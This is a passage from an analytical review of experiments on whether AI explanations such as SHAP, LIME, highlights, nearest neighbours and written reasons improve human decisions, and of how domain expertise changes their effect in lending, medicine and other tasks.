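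*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* also found no significant benefit from explanations, but here they did not make people more likely to follow the AI. Each of the 300 participants judged 50 people, predicting either whether they earned a high income or whether they would reoffend. A third had no AI help, a third saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an anchor. For income, people who saw the prediction were more accurate than those without help (p < 0.01), and adding the anchor made no significant difference (p = 0.28). For reoffending, neither the prediction nor the anchor significantly affected accuracy.

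Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. Anchors did not significantly change how often they followed it in either case. Only 14 of the 200 people with an AI were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation.

The experiments differ in too many ways to show why explanations increased acceptance in only one of them. One possible reason is that people barely read the anchors. They spent only seconds on each decision, and those who saw an anchor did not take meaningfully longer than those who saw only the prediction. Highlights inside a review are harder to ignore because people have to read the review anyway.

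### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld think explanations usually fail because they describe how the AI reached its answer without helping anyone check whether the answer is right. Their main example of a useful explanation is a path through a maze. Suppose an AI claims that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, people can only believe it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws the path, they can check whether it crosses a wall without knowing how the AI found it.

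Many problems in computer science are like this, in that finding a solution can take an enormous amount of work but checking a proposed one is quick. Even in a maze, though, a failed check shows only that the explanation is wrong. If the proposed path runs through a wall, there may still be another way out.

Whether an explanation helps depends more on the question than on the explanation's format. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a reliable encyclopedia is enough to check the AI's answer. Highlighting is not enough when the question is whether a film review is positive. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI highlights a reviewer's praise for the special effects and calls the review positive, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. Although the highlighted words are in the review and are positive, the reader still has to read the whole review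 to find out whether the AI is right.

Lending is even harder, because nothing in a loan file proves that someone will default. The applicant's SHAP bars show that three missed payments count heavily against them, and the officer can check the bank statements to confirm that the payments were missed. If one of them was a clerical error, the explanation is useful. But if the file is correct, the officer learns only that the model used accurate information, and of two people with identical files, one may default while the other repays.

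Fok and Weld acknowledge that an explanation can sometimes expose a serious mistake, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. They think this is rare because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. Even when the reason looks wrong, the person learns only that the AI's argument is bad and still has to work out the answer.

To support their view, they list 29 results from earlier experiments and judge whether each explanation let people check the AI's answer. Five did, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such advantage. The remaining three showed it, but confidence scores without explanations had achieved the same.

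The agreement is impressive, but Fok and Weld made these judgements themselves after the results were known, and it is not always obvious whether an explanation lets people check the AI's answer. Four of the five successes came from question-answering tasks and the fifth from mazes, while many of the failures came from predictions about human behaviour. These tasks also differ in whether a careful person could find the right answer at all. In a stronger test, independent judges would rate the explanations before seeing the results, or researchers would vary how easy the explanations are to check within a single experiment.

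### Explanations that make checking worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) did the second of these with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of finding the right answer against what they gain from it, and that copying the AI takes no effort, so people who accept wrong advice are not simply gullible.

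In an invented example, a right answer earns 10 cents and the AI is right 7 times in 10, so copying it earns 7 cents on average. Solving an easy maze alone takes effort that the person would pay 1 cent to avoid, so it is worth 10 − 1 = 9 cents. That is more than copying earns, whether or not the AI gives an explanation.

Solving a hard maze takes effort worth 5 cents. Doing it alone leaves 5 of the 10 cents a right answer earns, while copying the AI earns 7 cents on average, so the person copies. If the AI draws its path, checking it takes effort worth 1 cent, and in the 3 cases in 10 where the path is wrong, the person also has to solve the maze. Checking is therefore worth 10 − 1 − 0.3 × 5 = 7.5 cents, slightly more than copying, so the person checks and stops accepting wrong answers. If the path is hard to read and checking it takes effort worth 2 cents, the value falls to 6.5 cents and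 the person goes back to copying. If a right answer earns 20 cents instead, copying is worth 14 cents and solving the maze alone is worth 15, so the person does better to solve it than to copy, even without an explanation.

The experiments had 731 participants in total and used a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without explanations, but in harder mazes, explanations reduced this over-reliance. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also over-relied less when a right answer earned more money. In the last experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much money an explanation was worth to participants, who valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easy to understand.

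This could explain many disappointing results elsewhere, since people have no reason to use an explanation that saves them no work. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading an argument for an answer to a comprehension question takes about as much effort as answering the question. Likewise, when an AI lists a meal's ingredients, guessing the calories in each and adding them up is about as hard as guessing the calories in the whole meal.

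### Testing each account on the other's evidence

The maze experiments support Fok and Weld's view that explanations can help people catch mistakes if the answer is easy to check, which is why they cite them. But the experiments also show that being able to check is not enough. Showing the path did not reduce over-reliance in easy mazes, even though a path is at least as simple to follow there as in hard ones. Higher pay did reduce over-reliance, though it does not change what people can verify from an explanation. Fok and Weld partly accept this, since they describe checking as a matter of degree and mention that people differ in their willingness to think hard.

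The maze results that Vasconcelos and colleagues emphasise concern over-reliance, but Fok and Weld's table lists them as complementary performance. The two differ because someone who accepts fewer of the AI's wrong answers may still do worse than the AI, or worse than they would have done alone.

The failures that Fok and Weld collected show a limit to the argument about effort. Anyone who tries hard enough can solve a maze, but no amount of effort will reveal from six facts whether a defendant will reoffend. For such tasks, paying people more or simplifying the explanation may get them to study it more carefully, but a list of reasons still can't prove that the prediction is correct. The argument therefore needs Fok and Weld's condition that a person who makes the effort can learn whether the AI is right.

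The result of the experiment by Bansal and colleagues is hard to explain with either account. Participants had good reasons to check the AI, because copying it could not earn them the bonus and judging a beer review took them only about 17 seconds. Under both accounts, an explanation that neither proves the answer nor saves effort should have made no difference, but the explanations made people accept wrong answers more often.

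One possible reason is that highlights make people feel they have checked the answer when they haven't. Bansal and colleagues describe a review with a positive first sentence and a negative ending. Someone who sees the AI's answer "positive" and the first sentence in the same colour can easily stop reading there, which saves effort but skips the ending that would have revealed the mistake. When the AI also highlighted the negative sentence, people were less inclined to accept its wrong answers.

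Fok and Weld also cite evidence that simply having an explanation can increase trust, even if the explanation is poor. If so, every explanation is somewhat persuasive, and it reduces over-reliance only when it helps people check the prediction more than it persuades them to accept it. This would fit the small average effect in the meta-analyses, since most experiments use explanations that are hard to check and models that are more accurate than people. Following the model more often would then make people slightly more accurate, without making them better at judging when it is right. But this is an inference from separate experiments, and neither meta-analysis tested it.

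### Do feature contributions cause harmful switches?

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied how explanations persuade people. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice and answered again. For 102 of them, the advice came with SHAP contributions for a few of the car's features. The original model was right on 98 per cent of its test cases, so the researchers altered some of the data to make it fail. The advice in the experiment was right only half the time. Participants were not told during the task whether their answers were right.

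Matschak and colleagues counted harmful switches, where people gave up a right answer for wrong advice, and helpful switches, where they corrected a mistake after right advice. On average, each person made 1.0 harmful and 0.6 helpful switches in 12 decisions, so the AI made them slightly less accurate than they had been alone. However, the model was wrong half the time, and a bank would be unlikely to use such a model.

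The main finding is that explanations have two opposing effects on harmful switches. Participants afterwards rated how transparent and competent the AI had seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. People who had seen explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible, and people who gave higher ratings for competence and responsibility made more harmful switches. But among people who gave similar competence and responsibility ratings, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. Helpful switches showed no comparable pattern.

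However, the experiment does not show that explanations caused more harmful switches. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, and the published correlation between seeing them and harmful switches is 0.105, or about 1.14 harmful switches per person with explanations and 0.85 without. If explanations had no effect, a correlation at least this strong would still occur about 14% of the time with 200 participants. Helpful switches were also slightly more common with explanations (about 0.64 per person, against 0.56 without), and this difference could even more easily be due to chance.

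The rest of the argument depends on participants' ratings, which were not randomly assigned. Participants gave them after the 12 decisions, so their decisions could have influenced their ratings instead of the reverse. Someone who had just adopted the AI's answer several times might call it competent to justify doing so. Some people may also be more inclined than others both to follow advice and to give high ratings. Matschak and colleagues tested other versions of their statistical model and found that theirs fitted better, but a good fit can't establish the direction of influence.

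Even if the paper's causal account is correct, explanations have only a small effect on harmful switches. Explanations were weakly associated with perceived transparency (0.192), and perceived transparency had a weak overall association with harmful switches (0.173). Multiplying the two gives an estimated effect of about 0.03. The experiment provides better evidence that trust and a sense of shared responsibility are associated with over-reliance than that SHAP displays cause it.

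### Right advice with a wrong explanation

An explanation can also lead people to reject correct advice. Fok and Weld describe an AI that is right for the wrong reason. Suppose the bank's model correctly predicts that an applicant will default, mainly because of missed payments. Because of an unlucky sample of artificial cases, LIME gives the applicant's short time in the job as the main reason. The officer knows that the applicant has just moved to a better job, so the reason seems foolish and the officer rejects the prediction too. Without the explanation, the officer might have followed the advice.

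This mistake is easy to make because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Researchers who measure only over-reliance would miss it. An officer who avoids the mistake still gains nothing, because they have to judge the whole file again without a usable reason.

A loan officer who believes a wrong explanation may make the right decision this time but learn something false. Fok and Weld note that explanations can teach people patterns that they later use in their own decisions. An officer who repeatedly reads that a short time in a job leads to default could begin to refuse good applicants for that reason, even when the model is not available. To detect this, an experiment would have to test people afterwards without the AI.

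Better explanations may not make people more accurate. In the pilot for the beer-review experiment, participants were confused when the highlights did not seem to match the AI's answer, so Bansal and colleagues compared LIME's highlights with ones chosen by a person. More people found the AI helpful with the human highlights than with its confidence alone (70 against 57 per cent for beer reviews), but people who saw the human highlights were not significantly more accurate than those who saw LIME's (p = 0.19 for beers and 0.43 for books).

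For the admission questions, one of the researchers wrote an argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at about the same length. When the AI chose a wrong answer, participants read a competent argument for it. Better-written explanations can make this problem worse, because a clumsy justification for a wrong answer at least gives the reader a reason to hesitate.

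Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters less than whether it helps someone check the answer. A path through a maze helps with this even if a different program drew it after the AI had answered. SHAP contributions can describe the loan model exactly and still leave the officer unable to tell whether the applicant will repay.

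## Why does knowing the domain change the effect?

Two loan officers can learn different amounts from the same accurate SHAP display because one already knows more about who repays. Wang and Yin's participants benefited more from explanations when judging reoffending than when judging forest cover. The usual account is that people can check the reasons given for a model's prediction only by comparing them with their own.

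In the earlier example of the nurse with a new, better-paid job, an experienced officer knows that such people usually keep up their payments, so the job change looks like the wrong reason to predict default. A newcomer doesn't have this knowledge to check the reason against and can only accept it without evidence.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) mentions two kinds of knowledge that people can use in such a check, both from the earlier formal argument by Chen, Feng and colleagues. People may know whether a feature is relevant to the outcome, and they may know how it affects the outcome, including the direction and strength of the effect. The newcomer may know that job changes matter in lending but not know that this one should lower the risk.

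### When an odd reason is worth acting on

Noticing an implausible reason improves decisions only if such reasons usually come with wrong predictions. Suppose the model judges 100 applications and is right on 80. The experienced officer finds the model's main reason implausible for 12 of the 20 wrong predictions and 8 of the 80 right ones. The officer overrules the model in all of these cases, which corrects 12 mistakes and introduces 8, so the officer gets 84 applications right. The newcomer, who follows every prediction, gets 80 right.

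Domain knowledge can also make decisions worse. Suppose the model has learned a valid pattern that lenders have never noticed, so its main reason looks odd to the veteran officer for 24 of the right predictions and only 8 of the wrong ones. If the veteran overrules all 32, accuracy falls to 64 per cent, and the newcomer now does much better. Long experience can also make officers more confident without making them more accurate, and they may then overrule the model whatever the explanation shows.

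In both examples, the experienced officer follows wrong advice less often than the newcomer, so a study that measured only over-reliance would miss the harm in the second example.

### Feeling informed, being skilled and being a professional

Researchers use "expertise" to mean several things that need not go together. One is perceived familiarity, or how much people think they know, which Wang and Yin asked about in their pilot study. Another is skill, or how often people are right without help.

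People with professional training and experience may still lack skill at the particular task in an experiment. In a study of skin disease described below, the first diagnosis that unaided primary care physicians gave was correct in only 11.5 per cent of cases. Most of their medical knowledge has little to do with recognising a rare rash from one photograph.

Knowing about AI is different from knowing the domain. A data scientist who knows nothing about lending may still know that models do badly on unusual cases, or that SHAP bars have to be added up. This knowledge can give them grounds to doubt a prediction even if they can't judge the reasons behind it.

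### What people do with what they know

Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while they used an AI's advice. Most had a graduate degree, and 42 per cent considered themselves experts in machine learning or AI tools. Half judged from nine facts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed someone's profession from an online biography. All of them first judged 16 cases alone and later saw the same cases with the AI's prediction, which was right on 10. Eight cases also came with LIME weights, and the other eight with the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

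Participants who overruled the AI drew on beliefs about the answer, the features or AI. One knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn well, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Another saw that the AI had picked out "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", which suggested that the person's main job was not professor. Others discounted a prediction because the explanation gave gender a large weight, which they took as a sign of bias.

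People without a firm view of the answer looked for something wrong in the explanation. They tended to follow the AI if they found nothing wrong or couldn't understand the explanation. The newcomer at the bank does something similar.

On the income task, participants were right 61.1 per cent of the time alone, 60.6 per cent with LIME and 71.1 per cent with neighbours. On the biography task, the figures were 60.0, 64.4 and 71.2 per cent. LIME made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Neighbours also made them more accurate when the AI was right, but barely reduced their accuracy when it was wrong.

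The recordings show that people sometimes follow the AI even when they spot a bad reason for its answer. In ten cases, people who had classified a biography correctly switched to the AI's wrong answer after seeing LIME's highlights. In three of these they had only a weak view of their own, and in three they agreed with the explanation. In the other four they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words were meaningless, but still switched.

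The opposite mistake also occurred. In 6 of 95 cases where the AI agreed with a participant's earlier right answer, the participant abandoned that answer after seeing LIME's weights, mainly because a detail such as the exact weight of a feature looked wrong. This never happened with neighbours. The veteran loan officer could make the same mistake, though it was rare here.

Neighbours may have worked better partly because people need less knowledge to use them. Someone who knows little about salaries can still see that the AI was wrong about both neighbours. In cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, participants kept the right answer in 13 of the 15 where the display showed that the AI had been wrong about both neighbours, and in 11 of the other 23. Participants still had to judge whether the neighbours resembled the person in question, but the display could help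 with that too. One participant noticed an organisation in a neighbour's biography, worked out that it had to do with teaching, and changed their answer from "psychologist" to "teacher".

These figures are exploratory. Only 13 people did each task, they were seeing the cases for the second time, and no group saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Chen and colleagues didn't compare people who knew more and less about salaries or professions. Their study makes the proposed mechanism more believable by showing people using it, but doesn't show how much difference knowledge makes.

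### The same cases under two labels

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) came close to changing only how familiar the domain was, by giving the same cases two different labels. Some participants tried an app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on their weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they had a full stomach. For the others, the app judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The numbers stayed the same, but ten units of alcohol became a pH of 10, and a full or empty stomach became one of two values of a "PNEC rating".

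Participants saw 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation, then answered 16 new cases without either. The explanation was a counterfactual ("would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach") or a causal sentence with "because". People predicted the app's decision in two experiments, and in two others they decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical themselves.

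For each of these tasks, one experiment used an app that followed a standard formula for blood alcohol, and the other used an app that gave the opposite decision every time. The reversed app's explanations were also backwards. For example, one explanation was that a man was under the limit because he drank on an empty stomach. The four experiments had 720 participants in total.

The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the formula. The chemical cases have new labels but are scored by the same formula. Celar and Byrne report how often people agreed with the app, so 42 per cent agreement with the reversed app appears here as a 58 per cent match.

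| Task and subject | After the correct app | After the reversed app |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the app, alcohol | 66 | 58 |
| Predicting the app, chemicals | 56 | 48 |
| Own decision, alcohol | 63 | 57 |
| Own decision, chemicals | 57 | 47 |

People who judged alcohol gave more answers that fitted the formula than the chemicals group did, whichever app they had seen. They also rated the correct app's explanations as more helpful than the chemicals group did, and the reversed app's as much less helpful. This is good evidence that people who know a subject recognise implausible explanations, but the reversed app's decisions were also wrong, and participants may have reacted to those.

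The figures give less support to the idea that knowledge protects people from a bad model. When people predicted the app's answers, seeing the reversed version instead of the correct one lowered the match by 8 points for both alcohol and chemicals. For their own decisions, the match fell by 6 points for alcohol and 10 for chemicals. The alcohol group did better after seeing the reversed app mainly because its members started with better answers. The comparison is between separate experiments with different people, so a gap of a few points could easily be chance.

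Knowing the subject even made it harder to understand the reversed app. The alcohol group predicted its decisions correctly only 42 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, while the chemicals group was right 52 per cent of the time. Yet the alcohol group was more confident. Its members had seen the app get 16 cases backwards and still expected its decisions to match common sense about drinking. A veteran loan officer could likewise wrongly assume that the bank's model treats a move to a better job the way any lender would.

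Familiarity did not significantly change which kind of explanation worked better. With the correct app, people found counterfactuals more helpful than causal sentences when they had to predict its decisions, and they made slightly more accurate decisions of their own after seeing counterfactuals. With the reversed app, neither kind had an advantage. No group saw the app's decisions without explanations, so the experiments can't show whether explanations help more on a familiar subject.

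### Numerals that participants could not read

Images raise the same problem, because a person has to know how much a thing can vary before it becomes something else. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested this with handwritten numerals. Their 96 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, Britain or Ireland, judged whether a neural network had correctly read ordinary numerals and numerals in Kannada, a script from southern India. Half saw the Kannada numerals first. Each image came with three nearest neighbours, which the program chose using the network's internal weights, so this version of the method was not model-agnostic.

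Before each set, participants saw a printed example of every numeral, so they could compare shapes in both scripts. But they knew from experience how handwritten numerals vary in only one of the scripts, such as that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom.

People recognised the network's correct classifications almost every time for ordinary numerals and 90 per cent of the time for Kannada numerals. They spotted its errors 77 per cent of the time for ordinary numerals but only 43 per cent of the time for Kannada. They spent about 15 seconds on a wrong classification in either script, so haste doesn't explain the gap. Their ratings of trust in the network did not differ significantly between the scripts, even though they missed more than half of its errors in Kannada.

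The same people judged both scripts, and Ford and Keane matched the images on a measure of visual similarity, which rules out many other explanations. Kannada numerals might still be easier to confuse with one another. Testing people who read Kannada would settle this, because if familiarity is the cause, they should find the errors in Kannada numerals just as easily.

Here too, everyone saw explanations, so people might have found just as many errors without them. Ford and Keane cite an earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues that did have a group without explanations, but it used only ordinary numerals. People who saw neighbours still recognised the network's mistakes but judged them less wrong than people without neighbours did, so an example can somewhat persuade even people who have read a script all their lives.

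### Giving people the missing knowledge

Researchers can also give participants domain knowledge during an experiment. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns (2022) on peer-to-peer lending, in which private investors lend money to individual borrowers. None of the participants was an expert, and the AI that advised them was sometimes wrong. Some participants also received information on why factors such as a borrower's debts affect the decision to lend.

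People who had this information made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the AI's advice, and trusted the AI less. This tests the mechanism more directly than comparing two domains would, because the loans and the AI stayed the same. It also suggests that a bank could cheaply help new officers by adding a line to each feature on why it matters. But fewer risky loans doesn't necessarily mean better lending, because reading a page of reasons why borrowers default could make anyone more cautious, and cautious investors also turn away good borrowers.

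Ford and Keane cite two further experiments in which experts and novices differed in trust. Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf found that explanations raised trust among people who knew the domain but not among those who didn't. Nourani, King and Ragan found that domain experts trusted an AI more if they saw its correct answers first. Novices weren't affected by the order but overestimated the AI's accuracy. An expert who sees a good model make mistakes early on may therefore rely on it too little.

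### Judges and doctors

Professionals bring to an explanation both knowledge of the domain and rules about what they may consider. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby and colleagues (2022) gave US state court judges the recommendations of a pretrial risk assessment, along with counterfactuals that showed how a small change to the defendant's details would alter the output. The counterfactuals did not change the judges' decisions. The judges at first took the changes for real facts about the defendant, and once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them because they saw it as their job to decide about the actual person in front of them.

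The judges rejected the whole form of explanation as irrelevant, regardless of whether the model's reasons were plausible. Neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic account of expertise predicts this. A loan officer might react differently, since loan officers routinely tell customers what would get a loan approved.

Medical experiments mostly use explanations other than the four methods compared earlier, such as marks or heat maps on an image. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), the explanation was an annotation on the X-ray, and it helped doctors who were not specialists in the task. This can still fit the idea that explanations need expertise, because a doctor with general training may be able to recognise an abnormality once somebody points to it, even if they would have overlooked it alone.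 The annotation lets them check the answer with the knowledge they have. Because the benefit came from correct advice, the result doesn't show whether these doctors would have noticed a mark in the wrong place.

Specialists may have little left to gain from an explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

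Explanations can still make specialists more confident. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists trusted an AI more and were more confident in their own diagnoses when it gave reasons in words and marked the relevant regions of the image than when it gave only its classification. The added confidence is useful if the diagnosis is right, but it could equally be misplaced.

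### Skin disease, from lay people to physicians

The largest of these comparisons between lay people and professionals appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports two experiments. In one, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Three of the four groups also saw either a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons written by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI language model that can process images.

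Lay people were right 69.7 per cent of the time without the AI and 75.8 per cent of the time with it. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed by when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
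| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with showing only the prediction and confidence, they increased the accuracy gain by 4.8 points when the AI was right and the accuracy loss by 6.5 points when it was wrong. The extra loss was statistically significant (p = 0.035). If people always reacted this way, written reasons would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58 per cent of the time, so their harm would be easy to miss. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays.

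One example shows why lay people struggled. The AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a recognised warning sign. A dermatologist knows that harmless moles can look like this too, but to a lay person the reason sounds medical and fits the picture. Three dermatologists rated the quality of every explanation. When the AI was right, lay people's preference for text over heat maps and photographs of similar cases was most noticeable among explanations that the dermatologists rated poorly. A vague explanation contains little that anyone could recognise as false. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a statement from the university's medical engineering institute, reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

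Xu and colleagues suggest that displays for lay people might use similar photographs instead of text, because photographs invite comparison. Their figures support this only weakly. When the AI's prediction was wrong, people who saw similar photographs lost less than people who read the text, but slightly more than people who saw no explanation. All the photographs carried the same diagnosis the AI had given, so they could raise doubts only by looking different from the case being judged.

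In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. Their first diagnosis was right in 11.5 per cent of cases without the AI, and the AI raised that share by more than 20 percentage points. Its wrong predictions made almost no difference to their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice. Written reasons seemed to help them least, though the difference from the prediction alone could be due to chance (p = 0.268).

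The physicians' resistance is less impressive than it looks, because they had very little accuracy to lose. The AI was wrong on two or three of each physician's 12 cases. If the physicians' own accuracy on those cases was also about 11.5 per cent, the average physician had only 0.3 correct answers to lose, while lay people had about 1.4. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would also count as unaffected.

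To account for the difference in tasks, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. A larger share of them were "deferential", meaning they gave right answers only where the AI was right (p = 0.037). This is the study's best evidence that training matters, since both groups saw the same photographs and used the same AI.

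However, this measure of deference partly depends on skill. Someone who ignores the AI and is right 10 per cent of the time has an 81 per cent chance of misdiagnosing both cases where the AI is wrong, and so of looking deferential. At 25 per cent accuracy, the chance is 56 per cent. Students could appear more deferential than physicians just because they know fewer skin diseases. It would be better to count how often people adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

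Written reasons may also affect physicians more when they see them before giving their own answer. Among physicians shown written reasons, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points, the largest increase for any display. Columbia DBMI's statement, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, accordingly describes the persuasive effect as fading "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge earlier findings that AI misled medical experts in fields other than dermatology.

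Written reasons did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with the text than without AI (correlations of 0.49 and 0.08). When the AI was wrong, the text made this match worse for lay people. The same text could therefore make physicians more aware of their limits and lay people less aware, but neither result shows whether the two groups read it differently because of what they knew.

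### How much of the contrast is due to knowledge?

The experiments with numerals and drink-driving clearly show that people who know a domain catch more of a model's mistakes. It's much less certain that this knowledge makes explanations more useful. To show that, researchers would have to find that adding an explanation to the prediction helps people who know the domain more than it helps people who don't.

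| Comparison | What else differed besides knowledge | Was there a group without explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yin: reoffending and forest cover | Task, features and model | Yes |
| Celar and Byrne: alcohol and chemicals | Little except the labels | No |
| Ford and Keane: two sets of numerals | Shapes of the numerals | No |
| Xu and colleagues: lay people and physicians | Task, model and form of the answer | Yes |
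| Xu and colleagues: students and physicians | Age and general clinical experience | Yes |

The comparisons that come closest to varying only familiarity with the domain have no group without explanations. Most comparisons that include such a group also vary the task. The comparison of students and physicians includes one and keeps the task the same, but people can't be randomly assigned to become physicians, so the two groups may differ in more than familiarity. Both groups may also have been too inaccurate on their own for resistance to bad advice to show up.

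Differences in difficulty alone can make it look as if domain knowledge changes the effect of explanations. Suppose the model makes 20 wrong predictions in each of two tasks. Without help, people would be right on 16 of these cases in the familiar task and 10 in the unfamiliar one. With explanations, they keep half of those right answers in each task, so they end up right on 8 and 5 cases. They used the explanations no better in the familiar task, since their relative self-reliance (the share of right answers they keep when the model is wrong) is 50 per cent in both, but the higher final score makes them seem better at resisting wrong advice there.

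Experience can also change how much people rely on a model before they see any explanation. Chen, Liao and colleagues cite a child welfare study by Cheng and Chouldechova in which less experienced caseworkers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior ones tended to investigate further on their own. If researchers added explanations and found that senior staff made fewer harmful switches, most of that difference might have existed before the explanations were added. Prior knowledge also made no difference to performance in the first mushroom experiment, which is another reason for caution.

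### An experiment that would isolate it

Researchers could control who has domain knowledge by inventing a domain and teaching it to only some participants. For example, they could invent a crop disease with five measurable signs. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would spend an hour learning which signs raise the risk and why, while the others spend the hour on unrelated material. Everyone would then judge the same fields, once before and once after seeing advice from the same model.

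Within both the trained and untrained halves, one group sees the prediction and the model's confidence, and another also sees SHAP contributions. When the advice is wrong, trained people might keep 60 per cent of their right answers without the contributions and 70 per cent with them, while untrained people might keep 40 per cent without them and 35 per cent with them. The explanations would then help trained people by 10 percentage points and hurt untrained people by 5, so knowledge would change the effect of the explanations by 15 points. The researchers would need to repeat the calculation for right advice to find out whether trained people were also rejecting sound predictions.

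Some of the model's mistakes should come with sensible-looking reasons, and some of its correct predictions should rest on patterns the lesson left out. Otherwise, trained people would have an advantage in the experiment that real experts don't have. A short test without the AI would measure skill, and a questionnaire would measure how much people think they know. A third lesson, on how models fail, could show whether knowledge of AI can replace knowledge of the crop.

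A last pair of groups could see contributions that the researchers have shuffled among the features. Someone who knows the domain and reads the reasons should notice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small test of this kind with clinicians. The clinicians chose insulin doses for 10 cases, first on their own, then with the AI's dose, and then with the AI's dose and a scrambled explanation. Nobody told them that the explanation was faulty, and experts had first removed any scrambled reasons that might make sense in a rare patient. Shuffling shows whether people pay attention to the reasons, but not whether paying attention helps them, because a good dose may now come with a reason that makes no sense.

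The experiment would have to be large, because detecting that an explanation helps one group more than another takes about four times as many participants as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups. An hour's lesson is also a poor substitute for twenty years of working at a bank, so researchers would need to repeat the test with new and experienced loan officers on real files, and measure each officer's accuracy before showing anyone the model.
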